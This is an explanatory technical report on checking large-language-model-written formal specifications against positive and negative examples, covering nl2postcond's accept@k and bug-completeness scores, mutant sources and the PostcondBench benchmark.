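# Checking machine-written formal specifications against examples and test cases

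## What it means to test a specification

A formal specification states what a program or other system should do, in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. It can be a logical formula or an expression in an ordinary programming language, as long as it is unambiguous whether a given behaviour satisfies it. In formal verification, a tool called a verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every legal input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

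Formal specifications are scarce because writing them takes training and time. Researchers now ask large language models to draft them from requirements in plain English, but the draft may misstate the requirement. A verifier cannot detect this error because it checks the program only against the specification, not against the English. One remedy is to test the specification, much as a programmer tests code. The tester chooses concrete behaviours, decides whether each is right or wrong, and checks whether the specification accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones.

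### What a proof establishes

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification lacks a clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

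Verifying a program p against a formal specification S proves that, for every input x that S allows, S accepts the pair (x, p(x)). The proof does not refer to the English requirement. *MutDafny* (2025) points out that a flawed specification can therefore lead to a verified program that does not behave as intended.

Such programs are easy to produce. Amster and colleagues took 182 defective cases from CloverBench, a collection of textbook programs in the verification language Dafny. In each case the benchmark's designers had altered the requirement, the specification, or the specification and program together, so that the requirement and specification no longer matched. All 182 still verify, because the designers required every altered version to do so. The cases therefore show that the verifier does not protect against these errors, but they don't show how often the errors occur in practice.

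The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. *DafnyCert* (2026) recounts how researchers introduced a bug into a verified system with a small patch that disabled its deduplication of requests. The patched system still verified against the original specification. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a case in which the specification inherited the program's error. The program should have returned the largest element of a list but wrongly added 1 in its computation. When a translation step expressed Python's built-in maximum function in Dafny, it copied the faulty program's loop, including the extra 1. The program and specification then agreed, so the proof succeeded. The error showed only on negative values, which the program's documentation seems to exclude, so it would have done little harm here, but the same mechanism could do harm elsewhere.

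### Specification and intent as sets of behaviours

For a program that takes an input and returns an output, a behaviour is a pair of the two. The specification usually has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs are legal. The postcondition relates the input to the output and must hold after every successful run. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming problems in the language Lean, gives the example of removing the element at index k from an array. The precondition requires k to be smaller than the length of the array. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with the elements before position k unchanged and the later ones moved one place to the left.

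Other systems, such as a lift controller, run continuously and never return a final output. A behaviour of such a system is a trace, which records which basic statements are true at each moment in a sequence. The system's specification is usually a formula of temporal logic. The rest of this account applies to both traces and input-output pairs.

Let S be the set of behaviours that a specification accepts, and I the set that the requirement's author intends. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both count a specification as right when S = I. A specification is too weak if S contains behaviours outside I and too strong if S lacks some behaviours in I, and it can be both at once.

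Take the requirement "return the largest element of a non-empty list", and judge several specifications by four behaviours:

| Specification | [3, 1] gives 3 (right) | [3, 1] gives 7 (wrong) | [1, 3] gives 3 (right) | [1, 3] gives 1 (wrong) | Relation to the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list and at least every element | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | equal |
| The result is at least every element | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | too weak |
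| The result is at least every element and is the first element | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | too strong |
| The result is the first element | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts | both |
| True | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | too weak (vacuous) |
| False | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | too strong |

"The result is at least every element" allows 7 because no clause requires the result to be in the list. This mistake is easy to make. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found a similar one in an existing set of Dafny specifications. The specification for computing the maximum difference between any two elements of a list required only that the result be at least as large as every such difference, yet human reviewers had labelled it strong.

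"The result is the first element" fails in both directions, since for [1, 3] it rejects the correct output, 3, and accepts 1. When every input has exactly one right output, a specification that rejects that output must either accept a wrong one or accept nothing for that input. If it accepts nothing, no program can satisfy it. Dai and colleagues give an example of this second kind. Their task asks for the largest index at which a list element is smaller than its predecessor, or -1 if there is none. One candidate specification describes the index correctly but omits the -1 case, so it permits no output for a list that never descends. A specification can be too strong and still satisfiable if the requirement allows several answers. Lahiri notes that [4, 5] and [5, 4] are equally acceptable as the shared elements of two arrays. A specification that required ascending order would reject a correct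 program that returned [5, 4].

Agarwal and colleagues observe that a verifier may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and may fail to verify a correct program if the specification is too strong. An overly strong specification at least tends to get noticed, because someone has to find out why the proof fails.

A precondition that excludes legal inputs makes the specification too strong, since S then lacks every behaviour on those inputs. But the verifier also doesn't check the program on those inputs, so a faulty program can pass. *Neuro-Formal Verification* traces three of the five mistaken proofs it examines to such preconditions. In one, the precondition for a function that parses groups of parentheses required a non-empty string with no leading, trailing or doubled spaces, and the program failed on strings that this excluded.

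*DafnyCert* defines weakness without reference to intent. A specification is weak if two programs that verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input, and strong if no such pair exists. Anyone can confirm a verdict of "weak" by running both programs on that input. But the definition doesn't establish whether a specification matches the user's intent. "The result is the first element" is strong by this definition but wrong if the user wanted the largest element, while "the shared elements, in any order" is weak but may be exactly what the user wanted.

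### Why the intent supplies no formal ground truth

A tool cannot compare S with I directly, because I is not written in a formal language. Any formal version of I would itself be a specification, open to the same doubt as S. As Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization*, a position paper from Microsoft Research, programmers can test code against a specification but have nothing comparable for testing a generated specification. The paper states that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers.

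Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, and another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that was repeated. The example comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 produced postconditions for both readings. The English supports either reading, and only the programmer's own statement that the result should be [1, 3, 4] settles which one is right.

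A common substitute is a reference specification, written by an expert and taken as correct. Agarwal and colleagues object that this is expensive, since every problem needs its own expert-written reference. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, stress that many differently worded postconditions can express the same property, so matching a candidate's text against the reference penalises correct answers. Testing for logical equivalence would avoid that problem, but Lahiri (2024) finds it too strict, because it gives a nearly complete specification the same failing mark as "true".

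Examples are easier to judge than formulas, since a user who cannot read nested quantifiers can usually say what the output should be for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Tests based on examples can also be done before any code is written. They assume that the user already has an answer for each case, but for inputs nobody had thought about, the user may decide on an answer only when asked. The set I is an idealisation to that extent.

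### The acceptance check and the rejection check

A positive example is a behaviour the specification should accept, and a negative example is one it should reject. Let P be a finite set of positive examples and N a finite set of negative ones. The specification passes the acceptance check if every member of P is in S, and the rejection check if no member of N is in S.

Ye and colleagues supply both kinds of example for the array problem. In a positive example, removing the element at position 2 (counting from zero) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5]. One negative example has an illegal input, position 5 in an array whose last position is 4. Three others keep the legal input but change the output to [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] or [1, 2, 4, 4]. Each of these wrong outputs violates a different clause of the postcondition. If a model leaves out the clause about length, its specification accepts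 [1, 2, 4], an error that the rejection check detects and the acceptance check would miss.

The general weakness of the acceptance check is that deleting a clause can never make a specification fail it. Even "true", which has no clauses, passes on any examples. Endres and colleagues use "true" to explain why they need a second measure. The rejection check has the opposite weakness, because adding a clause can never make a specification fail it, and "false" always passes.

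Researchers therefore use the checks together. Endres and colleagues, Zhang and Zhai, and Lahiri (2024) all count rejections only for a specification that has already passed the acceptance check, which rules out "false", a specification that rejects everything. Agarwal and colleagues require a specification to accept every positive example and reject every negative one. Researchers usually generate the negative examples. Lahiri alters the outputs of correct tests, while Endres and colleagues run mutants, which are faulty variants of a program.

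A failure on a correctly labelled example proves that S is wrong. S is too strong if it rejects a positive example and too weak if it accepts a negative one. Passing every example doesn't prove that S is correct, because the examples may miss its errors. Suppose the only examples for the largest-element task are 3 as a right answer for [3, 1] and 7 as a wrong one. The specification "the result is the first element" passes both, and exposing its error requires a list whose first element isn't the largest, such as [1, 3]. Lahiri (2026) considers it harder to test well whether S rejects wrong outputs than whether it accepts right ones, because the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

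### Conflicting names for the two checks

The literature has no common vocabulary, and the same words are used with opposite meanings. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a postcondition "incomplete" if it rejects a correct output and "unsound" if it accepts an incorrect one. Endres and colleagues instead call a postcondition incomplete if it lets faulty programs through.

| Source | Year | Name for the acceptance check | Name for the rejection check |
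|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues | 2023 | correctness | completeness, bug-completeness |
| Lahiri | 2024 | correctness or soundness | completeness |
| Lahiri | 2026 | soundness | completeness |
| Zhang and Zhai | 2026 | correctness | completeness, bug-completeness |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2026 | completeness | soundness |
| Dai and colleagues | 2026 | completeness | soundness |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | completeness | soundness |

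Both usages make sense. If a specification is a claim about correct programs, it is sound if it is true of them and complete if it captures enough to tell them from incorrect ones. If it is a filter on behaviours, it is sound if it lets through only intended behaviour and complete if it lets through all of it. The specification "true", which accepts every behaviour, is therefore complete on the second usage but about as incomplete as a specification can be on the first. A reported completeness score means little until the reader knows which convention the paper follows. From here on, this report uses the neutral terms "acceptance check" and "rejection check", whatever a given paper calls them.

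## Postconditions run on test suites and faulty programs

A tester can check a postcondition written as a Python or Java assertion by running the program on an input and evaluating the assertion on that input and the resulting output. In 2023, Endres and colleagues used this procedure to define two scores, one for the acceptance check and one for the rejection check. They called the task of translating natural language into postconditions nl2postcond. The final version of their study appeared in 2024.

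Endres and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, which are long superseded, so the results below are of interest mainly for how the scores behave. The scores are still in use. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) applies one of them to preconditions as well as postconditions. Zhang and Zhai report renamed versions of the scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *SPECMIND*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2026) test newer models against the mutants that Endres and colleagues generated.

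### Test-set correctness and accept@k

Each problem in the study has a description in English, a reference implementation r, and a set T of test inputs. T doesn't need to include the right outputs, because running r on an input i produces the right output r(i). Endres and colleagues assume that r is deterministic and returns a single value.

Ideally a postcondition would count as correct only if it accepted (i, r(i)) for every legal input i. Establishing that takes a verifier and often manual proof work, so they let the tests stand in for the full set of inputs. A postcondition is *test-set correct* if

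post(i, r(i)) is true for every i in T.

This is the acceptance check, with the pairs (i, r(i)) as positive examples. A postcondition that fails on even one input out of several hundred counts as wrong. The model that writes the postcondition never receives T, though some prompts include r.

A model may write a different postcondition each time, so Endres and colleagues collected m postconditions per problem and reported *accept@k*. This is the chance that a random choice of k out of the m includes at least one that is test-set correct, averaged over all problems. They took the idea from pass@k, the score that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used for generated programs. If c of the m postconditions are correct, the value for one problem is

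accept@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that all k choices are wrong. Suppose that two of ten postconditions are correct. Then accept@1 is 0.2, accept@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, and accept@10 is 1. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/m)^k would give 0.67 for k = 5, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

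This study generates ten postconditions per problem, so accept@1 is the average share that are correct and accept@10 is the share of problems with at least one correct postcondition. Accept@10 is therefore never lower than accept@1. Chen and colleagues note that a score of this kind can be read as the result of an oracle who knows the tests and picks the best of the k samples. A user without a reference implementation has no such oracle and may pick a wrong postcondition from the ten, so accept@1 is closer to what that user can expect.

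### The bug-completeness score

The second score measures how much a postcondition rules out. In principle Endres and colleagues could have compared each candidate with the strongest postcondition of r, which captures everything that r guarantees about its output, but computing it is intractable. They counted mutants instead. Let CM be a set of mutants, and let c(i) be the output of mutant c on input i. The *bug-completeness score* of a postcondition is

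(number of mutants c in CM for which post(i, c(i)) is false for at least one i in T) / (number of mutants in CM).

A single rejection anywhere in T kills a mutant. A postcondition that kills all of them has a score of 1, and the paper calls it *bug-complete*. The score also applies to a set of postconditions, where a mutant counts as killed if any test-set-correct postcondition in the set rejects it.

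The definition requires each mutant to differ from r on at least one input in T, since otherwise the tests give no evidence that it is faulty. It also requires any two mutants to differ from each other on some input in T, so that copies of the same mistake don't count separately. Endres and colleagues used a stricter rule in the experiment, keeping only one mutant from any group that failed the same set of tests.

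They compute the score only for postconditions that are test-set correct. This rule also matters for postconditions less extreme than "false". A mutant typically gives wrong outputs for some inputs and agrees with r on the rest. Without the rule, a postcondition that wrongly rejects one of the correct outputs would get credit for killing the mutant, even though the rejection has nothing to do with the mutant's fault.

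Relying on r also causes a problem when a requirement allows several right answers. The reference implementation returns only one of them, so a program that returns another right answer differs from r and enters CM as a mutant. A postcondition that correctly accepts this program then loses points. The score therefore works best for problems with one right output per input.

### The remove-duplicates example

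The earlier example of removing duplicates from a list shows how the two scores interact. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing Natural Language Intent into Program Specifications via Large Language Models*, the first version of the paper, reproduce the function's docstring, the description that a Python programmer places at the top of a function. It reads "From a list of integers, remove all elements that occur more than once", and then requires the remaining elements to keep their order. As before, the programmer wants [1, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. GPT-4 wrote these two postconditions, among others:

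- `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))`
- `all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)`

The first postcondition requires the output to contain exactly as many distinct numbers as the input. In the intended pair, the input has four distinct numbers (1, 2, 3 and 4) and the output has three (1, 3 and 4). The postcondition therefore rejects a correct output, so it is not test-set correct.

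The second postcondition requires every returned number to occur exactly once in the input. The numbers 1, 3 and 4 each occur once in [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so the postcondition accepts the pair. If this were the only test, the postcondition would be test-set correct and qualify for a bug-completeness score.

Three example mutants return [1, 2, 3, 4], [] and [1, 3] on this input. The once-only condition rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. It accepts [], which contains no number to violate it, and [1, 3], because both numbers occur once in the input. It therefore kills one of the three mutants and scores 1/3. It lacks the converse condition, that every number occurring once in the input must appear in the output. Adding that condition kills the other two mutants, since 1 is missing from [] and 4 is missing from [1, 3].

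The score is now 3/3, but the postcondition is still too weak. It accepts [4, 3, 1], which has the right numbers in the wrong order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which repeats a number. Adding a mutant that returns [4, 3, 1] would lower the score from 3/3 to 3/4 without any change to the postcondition.

| Postcondition | [1, 3, 4] (right) | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [] | [1, 3] | [4, 3, 1] | Score on the first three mutants |
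|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output have equally many distinct numbers | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | none (would be 2/3) |
| Every returned number occurs once in the input | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | 1/3 |
| The same, plus the converse | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | 3/3 |
| The output is the list of numbers that occur once, in input order | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 3/3 |

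The size comparison shows why the acceptance check has to come first. It would kill two of three mutants, twice as many as the once-only condition, even though it rejects the right output and accepts [1, 2, 3, 4], the output under the other reading of the docstring. Its failure is also partly luck, since a model that receives only the docstring cannot determine which reading the programmer built into r. Test-set correctness measures agreement with r, even on behavior that the description leaves open.

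A larger test suite can raise a kill score, because rejecting a mutant's output on one input is enough to kill it. The output [1, 3] could come from a program whose loop stops one element too early and never reads the final 4. The once-only condition accepts that output. On [5, 5], the same program reads only the first 5 and returns [5] instead of []. The condition rejects this because 5 occurs twice in the input. More inputs would not help against a mutant that always returns [], because the once-only condition always accepts an empty list.

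The last postcondition in the table rejects every wrong output, but it describes the whole function and is practically a program for computing it. Endres and colleagues noticed that models tend to write postconditions like this and designed their prompts with that in mind.

### The design of the study

The problems came from existing code-generation benchmarks, a reuse that Lahiri (2024) credits to Endres and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had published HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that wrong programs often passed these tests, and built a framework called EvalPlus to extend them. They had ChatGPT write difficult inputs for each problem, then altered these automatically, for instance by adding 1 to an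 integer or repeating an item in a list. They wrote a precondition for each function to discard illegal inputs, and used the reference solution to get the correct outputs. Endres and colleagues call the extended version of HumanEval EvalPlus, and count about 775 tests per problem in it.

Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. These errors affect nl2postcond because it treats r as correct. If r is wrong on a test input, a postcondition that states the true requirement fails the acceptance check.

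GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were OpenAI's chat models at the time, and StarChat was an open model with 16 billion parameters, tuned to help programmers. Endres and colleagues asked in every prompt for exactly one assertion over the function's inputs and return value. They used a full prompt, which the paper calls "base", and a simple prompt, each with and without the reference code. In the simple prompt, they told the model to capture one aspect of the function without implementing it. They generated ten postconditions for each combination of problem, prompt version and model, for a total of 19,680.

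Endres and colleagues also used a language model to write the faulty programs, or mutants. The traditional method changes one or two operators in the reference program, for example "<" to "≤". They doubted that this approximates real bugs, because the results stay close to the original code, whereas a person may make a subtle mistake in a program structured quite differently. So they had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and kept those that failed a test. For problems that yielded few wrong programs, they requested 200 more with a deliberate error. After removing duplicates, they had 4 to 233 mutants per problem, with a median of 55.

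### The trade-off between simple and full postconditions

These are the 2023 results for the prompts without reference code:

| Model | Prompt | accept@1 | accept@10 | Average share of mutants killed by correct postconditions | Problems with a bug-complete postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | full | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 61.6% |
| GPT-4 | simple | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | full | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 42.1% |
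| GPT-3.5 | simple | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 29.3% |
| StarChat | full | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 7.3% |
| StarChat | simple | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 6.7% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct postcondition for 158 of the 164 problems, giving the best accept@10 of 0.96. On the acceptance check, 77% of GPT-4's postconditions from the simple prompt were correct, compared with 63% from the full prompt. But the full prompt did better on the rejection check, where its correct postconditions killed 85% of mutants on average, compared with 52% for the simple prompt.

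A string-editing problem from HumanEval shows how this happens. The function should replace spaces with underscores, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single hyphen. With the full prompt, GPT-4 generated a postcondition for the whole rule, which included a ban on two underscores in a row. But two consecutive spaces should become two underscores, so the postcondition rejects correct outputs. With the simple prompt, GPT-4's postcondition required only that the result contain no spaces. Every correct output meets this condition, but so does the output of a faulty program that deletes the spaces.

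The averages in the table cover only correct postconditions, so they leave out the full prompt's more frequent failures. A fairer comparison counts a failed postcondition as killing nothing. Multiplying GPT-4's first and third scores gives roughly 0.54 for the full prompt and 0.40 for the simple one. These figures are approximate because Endres and colleagues averaged the kill scores problem by problem, but they suggest that the full prompt keeps its advantage despite failing more often. The choice of prompt still depends on the use, because a wrong assertion in running software raises false alarms, while a weak one only misses some bugs.

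Across the three models, the simple prompt's advantage on accept@1 was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the full prompt's advantage on mutants fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06, as Endres and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper). The second result was weaker because of StarChat, which killed no more mutants with the full prompt than with the simple one, and slightly fewer when the prompt included the reference code, so the trade-off is a finding about only the two OpenAI models.

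Combining several simple postconditions for the same function helped little in this study. A single simple postcondition from GPT-4 killed every mutant on 26.2% of problems, and pooling all the correct ones for a problem raised this only to 29.3%. Pooling could help more if each postcondition covered a different aspect of the function, but the ten attempts were independent, so nothing steered the model towards aspects it had not yet covered.

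Including the reference code made no significant difference to accept@1 (p = 0.42). It raised the average kill score by about 5%, which was just short of significance. Endres and colleagues attribute the rise to postconditions that reimplement the code in the prompt. This kind of gain has limited value if the code is faulty, because the postcondition then repeats the fault, as in the earlier example of the largest list element.

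Kill scores were also lower on mutants that GPT-3.5 had produced while trying to solve the problem than on deliberately wrong ones. On the mutants from real attempts, GPT-4's averages fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for the full prompt and from 0.52 to 0.40 for the simple one.

### Nine kinds of postcondition

Endres and colleagues classified 900 postconditions by hand, covering 139 problems, to find out what they checked. GPT-4 wrote all of them from the simple prompt, without reference code. Two of the researchers developed the categories on 230 postconditions, and one labelled the other 670. A third of the postconditions joined several conditions with "and", so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

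| Kind | Example | Share of postconditions | Mutants killed on average | Killed when only honest mistakes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | the result is an integer | 47.4% | 27% | 14% |
| Arithmetic bounds | the result is at least 0 | 30.8% | 34% | 23% |
| Container property | the result is longer than the input | 27.0% | 57% | 45% |
| Arithmetic equality | the first element is twice the input | 17.5% | 89% | 82% |
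| Implication | if the text contains no "A", the result is False | 12.7% | 64% | 58% |
| Element property | the first element is even | 12.6% | 53% | 39% |
| Format check | the result starts with "ab" | 11.2% | 57% | 43% |
| Property of all elements | every character is a letter | 8.3% | 44% | 23% |
| Null check | the result is not empty (Python's None) | 4.4% | 50% | 40% |

Type checks were the most common kind of postcondition and the weakest, because they accept any wrong answer of the right type, and wrong programs seldom return the wrong type. Endres and colleagues suggest that the mutants contained few type errors because the problem statements already tell the programmer which types to use. By contrast, an arithmetic equality requires part of the output to equal a calculated value, so nearly any error in that part violates it.

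The kinds of postcondition did not differ significantly in how often they were test-set correct, so a high acceptance rate does not show whether a model has written equalities or type checks. That distinction helps to explain StarChat's scores. Most of its correct postconditions were only type checks, compared with 16% of GPT-4's, although Endres and colleagues did not count StarChat's systematically.

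### How often the tests let a wrong postcondition through

Test-set correctness gives a wrong verdict when a postcondition is too strong and the tests lack an input that would show it. For the remove-duplicates function, "the output is shorter than the input" is too strong. It accepts the right output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], where three of the five numbers remain, but rejects the right output for [1, 2, 3], where all three remain. If every list in the test suite contained a repeated number, the postcondition would pass.

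Endres and colleagues found that 1.1% of the 900 postconditions in their hand-labelled sample, or about ten, had passed the EvalPlus tests despite being incorrect. All were for the same problem and went wrong on negative inputs. When they recalculated GPT-4's results with the original HumanEval tests, which cover the same problems with far fewer inputs, they found 7% false positives for accept@10. They concluded that test-set correctness is a reasonable approximation of true correctness on EvalPlus, but perhaps less so on HumanEval.

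The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since 1.1% is a share of individual postconditions while accept@10 is a score over problems. The lower figure also covers only simple postconditions. A postcondition that describes the whole function makes more claims that could be false on an untested input, so the error rate for the full prompt may well be higher. Still, the comparison is good reason to distrust an acceptance score based on fewer than ten tests per problem.

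### Historical bugs in Java projects

The EvalPlus problems are short, self-contained functions. To try the method on larger software, Endres and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs from the history of 17 Java projects. For each bug, it contains the code before and after the repair, tests that trigger the bug, and tests of the surrounding code. They could use 525 bugs, whose repairs had changed 840 functions. They gave GPT-4 and StarChat the simple prompt with the comments from the source file and some related code, with or without the buggy function.

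A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all the tests on the repaired version and failed at least one on the buggy version. These are the same two checks as before. The repaired version serves as the reference implementation and the buggy version serves as a single mutant, which is how Le and colleagues describe the buggy version in a similar experiment of their own.

GPT-4 did best when the prompt included the buggy code. In this setting, 39% of its postconditions were test-set correct, and 75% of the functions had at least one correct postcondition out of ten. GPT-4 caught 47 bugs with the code in the prompt and 35 without it, while StarChat caught 24 with it and 19 without. Together, the two models caught 64 different bugs across both prompts, about 12% of the 525. The first version of the paper gives this total as 70, but in the final version 70 is the number of buggy functions.

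One of the 64 bugs is in Apache Commons CLI, a library for command-line programs. A text-wrapping function sometimes produced lines that were too long, although its comment described one parameter as the number of characters per line. From the comment alone, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed this width, and the buggy version violated it. The method works best in cases like this, where the comment states the requirement and the code contradicts it.

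Endres and colleagues reached the total of 64 by using the repaired code to tell justified alarms from false ones. A developer looking for an unknown bug would not have that code and would have to investigate every alarm. Even in GPT-4's best setting, 61% of the postconditions either failed to compile or rejected the repaired code. The repaired and buggy versions differ only slightly, so most of the postconditions that rejected the repaired code would probably have raised an alarm on the buggy code too.

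nl2postcond also compares its results with two earlier tools. One of them, TOGA, uses a neural network to predict the expected outcome of a particular test. Of the 101 bugs that nl2postcond or TOGA caught, nl2postcond alone caught 59, TOGA alone caught 37, and both caught only 5. Most of the bugs TOGA caught involved exceptions, which are errors that abort a program's run. A postcondition applies only after a successful run, so the nl2postcond assertions could not express that a function should have thrown an exception. TOGA missed 52 of the 64 bugs nl2postcond caught because no automatically generated test reached the faulty code.

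Daikon, the other tool, runs a program many times and proposes conditions that held on every run. On the same 101 bugs, only three of its postconditions met the criteria for catching a bug, and two of those were incorrect. One was for a function from a mathematics library. It required the result to be close to 1.00002 or 1.5, apparently because the tests had produced no other values, but the repaired function can return many other positive numbers. The condition still met the criteria because it passed every test on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one. GPT-4's postcondition for the same function, that the result is at least 0, is true in general. Endres and colleagues read all the bug-catching postconditions from their own method and judged that most did not overfit the tests in this way. The low error rate they had measured on EvalPlus cannot be assumed to hold for Defects4J,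 where the tests are different and let at least two wrong postconditions through.

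## Where the faulty programs come from, and what a kill score means

A kill score measures a postcondition against a particular set of faulty programs, so a different set can give a different score. Take the earlier task of returning the largest element of a non-empty list, and the postcondition "the result is at least every element", which is too weak. Suppose the reference program starts with the first element as its best value so far and replaces that value whenever it finds a larger one. Four small changes have these effects:

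| Change to the program | Output for [1, 3] | Output for [-3, -1] | Does the postcondition kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for smaller elements instead of larger ones | 1 | -3 | yes |
| Stop before the last element | 1 | -3 | yes |
| Start from 0 instead of the first element | 3 | 0 | no |
| Compare with "≥" instead of ">" | 3 | -1 | no, and the output is always right |

If the mutants are the program that looks for smaller elements and the one that stops early, the postcondition scores 2/2 even though it is too weak. Adding the program that starts from 0 lowers the score to 2/3. The program with "≥" should not count because it is an *equivalent mutant*, which behaves like the original on every input, so no correct postcondition can kill it.

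The test inputs matter too. The program that starts from 0 goes wrong only when every element is negative. If the test suite contains no such list, this program looks just as harmless as the one with "≥".

### Four sources of mutants

Traditional mutation tools make each faulty program by applying one mutation operator, a rule for a small change such as replacing a comparison sign or deleting a call. For PostcondBench, a benchmark released in May 2026, Zhang and Zhai used 11 such operators for each language, following the tools Mutmut for Python and PIT for Java. Applying the operators thousands of times takes little computation, but the resulting faults are not very varied.

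A language model can also introduce faults. Zhang and Zhai's software removes a line that contains a condition, a loop header or a method call, then prompts GPT-4o-mini to write a defective replacement, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. Endres and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 write whole programs with a deliberate mistake, so the structure could change as well.

A model's failed attempts at a task contain unintended mistakes, which Endres and colleagues found harder to kill than mistakes made on request. But a model that nearly always solves the task produces few failures to collect, and a different model may make different mistakes.

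Historical bugs are mistakes that developers made and later repaired. They are the most realistic source, but Zhang and Zhai point out that a repaired function usually comes with only one buggy version. A postcondition that rejects this version may still accept many other wrong results. Zhang and Zhai therefore chose mutants, citing earlier research that linked detecting mutants to detecting real faults.

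### Which mutants count

Zhang and Zhai discard a mutant if it passes all of the project's tests. This removes equivalent mutants and faulty programs whose fault the tests never reach. They also discard mutants that crash during normal use, because a crash leaves nothing for a postcondition to check.

Duplicate mutants distort any score that is a proportion. Suppose that seven of ten mutants contain the same off-by-one error, and the other three contain different errors. A postcondition that rejects only the off-by-one error scores 0.7, but without the duplicates it scores 0.25. Duplicates make no difference if a postcondition must kill every mutant, because a postcondition that kills one copy kills them all.

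### How Zhang and Zhai built PostcondBench

PostcondBench tests models on code from real projects, where a function often depends on other parts of the software. It contains 210 Python and 210 Java functions from 121 open-source projects. Zhang and Zhai started from 10,000 popular repositories and could set up 941 of them automatically. A function qualified only if it had a comment of more than 15 words, was long or branching enough to be non-trivial, and had tests that ran at least 90% of its lines. They then kept only functions with at least five usable mutants. The final benchmark averages 27 mutants per Python function and 22 per Java function.

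The models write their postconditions in icontract for Python and the Java Modeling Language for Java. Both notations can refer to values from before the run, for example to state that a list has grown by one. A model normally supplies several postconditions for a method. The set is correct if all of them hold throughout the project's tests. A correct set is complete if every mutant violates at least one of its postconditions. Because a set that kills 26 of 27 mutants is incomplete, these results are not comparable with the average kill scores in the previous section.

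Each method also has a ground-truth set of postconditions. To draft it, Zhang and Zhai gave GPT-5-mini the method, the surrounding project and the exact lines where each mutant differed from the original. They asked for postconditions that would hold for the original and fail for the mutants. The draft became the ground truth if it passed the tests and killed every mutant, which happened for 276 of the 420 methods (66%). For the rest, two experts, who could also see the mutants, revised the draft until it met the same criterion.

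Each ground-truth set shows that a complete answer is possible for that method, but the set may be complete only for the listed mutants. In the largest-element example, a drafter who knew the three faulty programs could write "the result is at least every element, and is negative if they all are". This specification kills all three but still accepts -1 as the largest element of [-5, -3].

Zhang and Zhai stress that scoring uses only the tests and mutants, not the ground truth. The tested models therefore lose no points for disagreeing with GPT-5-mini's answers. But anyone who later uses the ground-truth sets as reference specifications or training data will inherit their gaps.

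GPT-5-mini's drafts also affected which methods stayed in the benchmark. All 135 Python methods that it solved stayed, but only 75 of the 162 that it failed did, because the experts could not complete the rest. This raised the share of methods that GPT-5-mini could solve, which may help the larger GPT-5. Zhang and Zhai see no bias in this, since the experts alone decided what to exclude.

### Mutants that no postcondition kills

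The experts excluded 87 of the 297 Python methods they considered (29%) and 24 of the 234 Java methods (10%). In many of these cases, the mutants were faulty but the specification language could not express the fault. Some Python methods return an iterator, which produces its items only once, so a postcondition that inspected the items would use them up and break the program. Other methods write to a log, which the project's tests can examine but a postcondition cannot. One Java method changes a message at random, and its test calls it 1,000 times to check that some changes occur. A postcondition examines only a single call, and a call that leaves the message unchanged may be correct.

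Another mutant survived because the test was wrong. A Python method should return the k points nearest to a given origin. The mutant returned the right points in a different order, so it failed a test that expected a particular order. Zhang and Zhai removed two mutants of this kind after checking them by hand.

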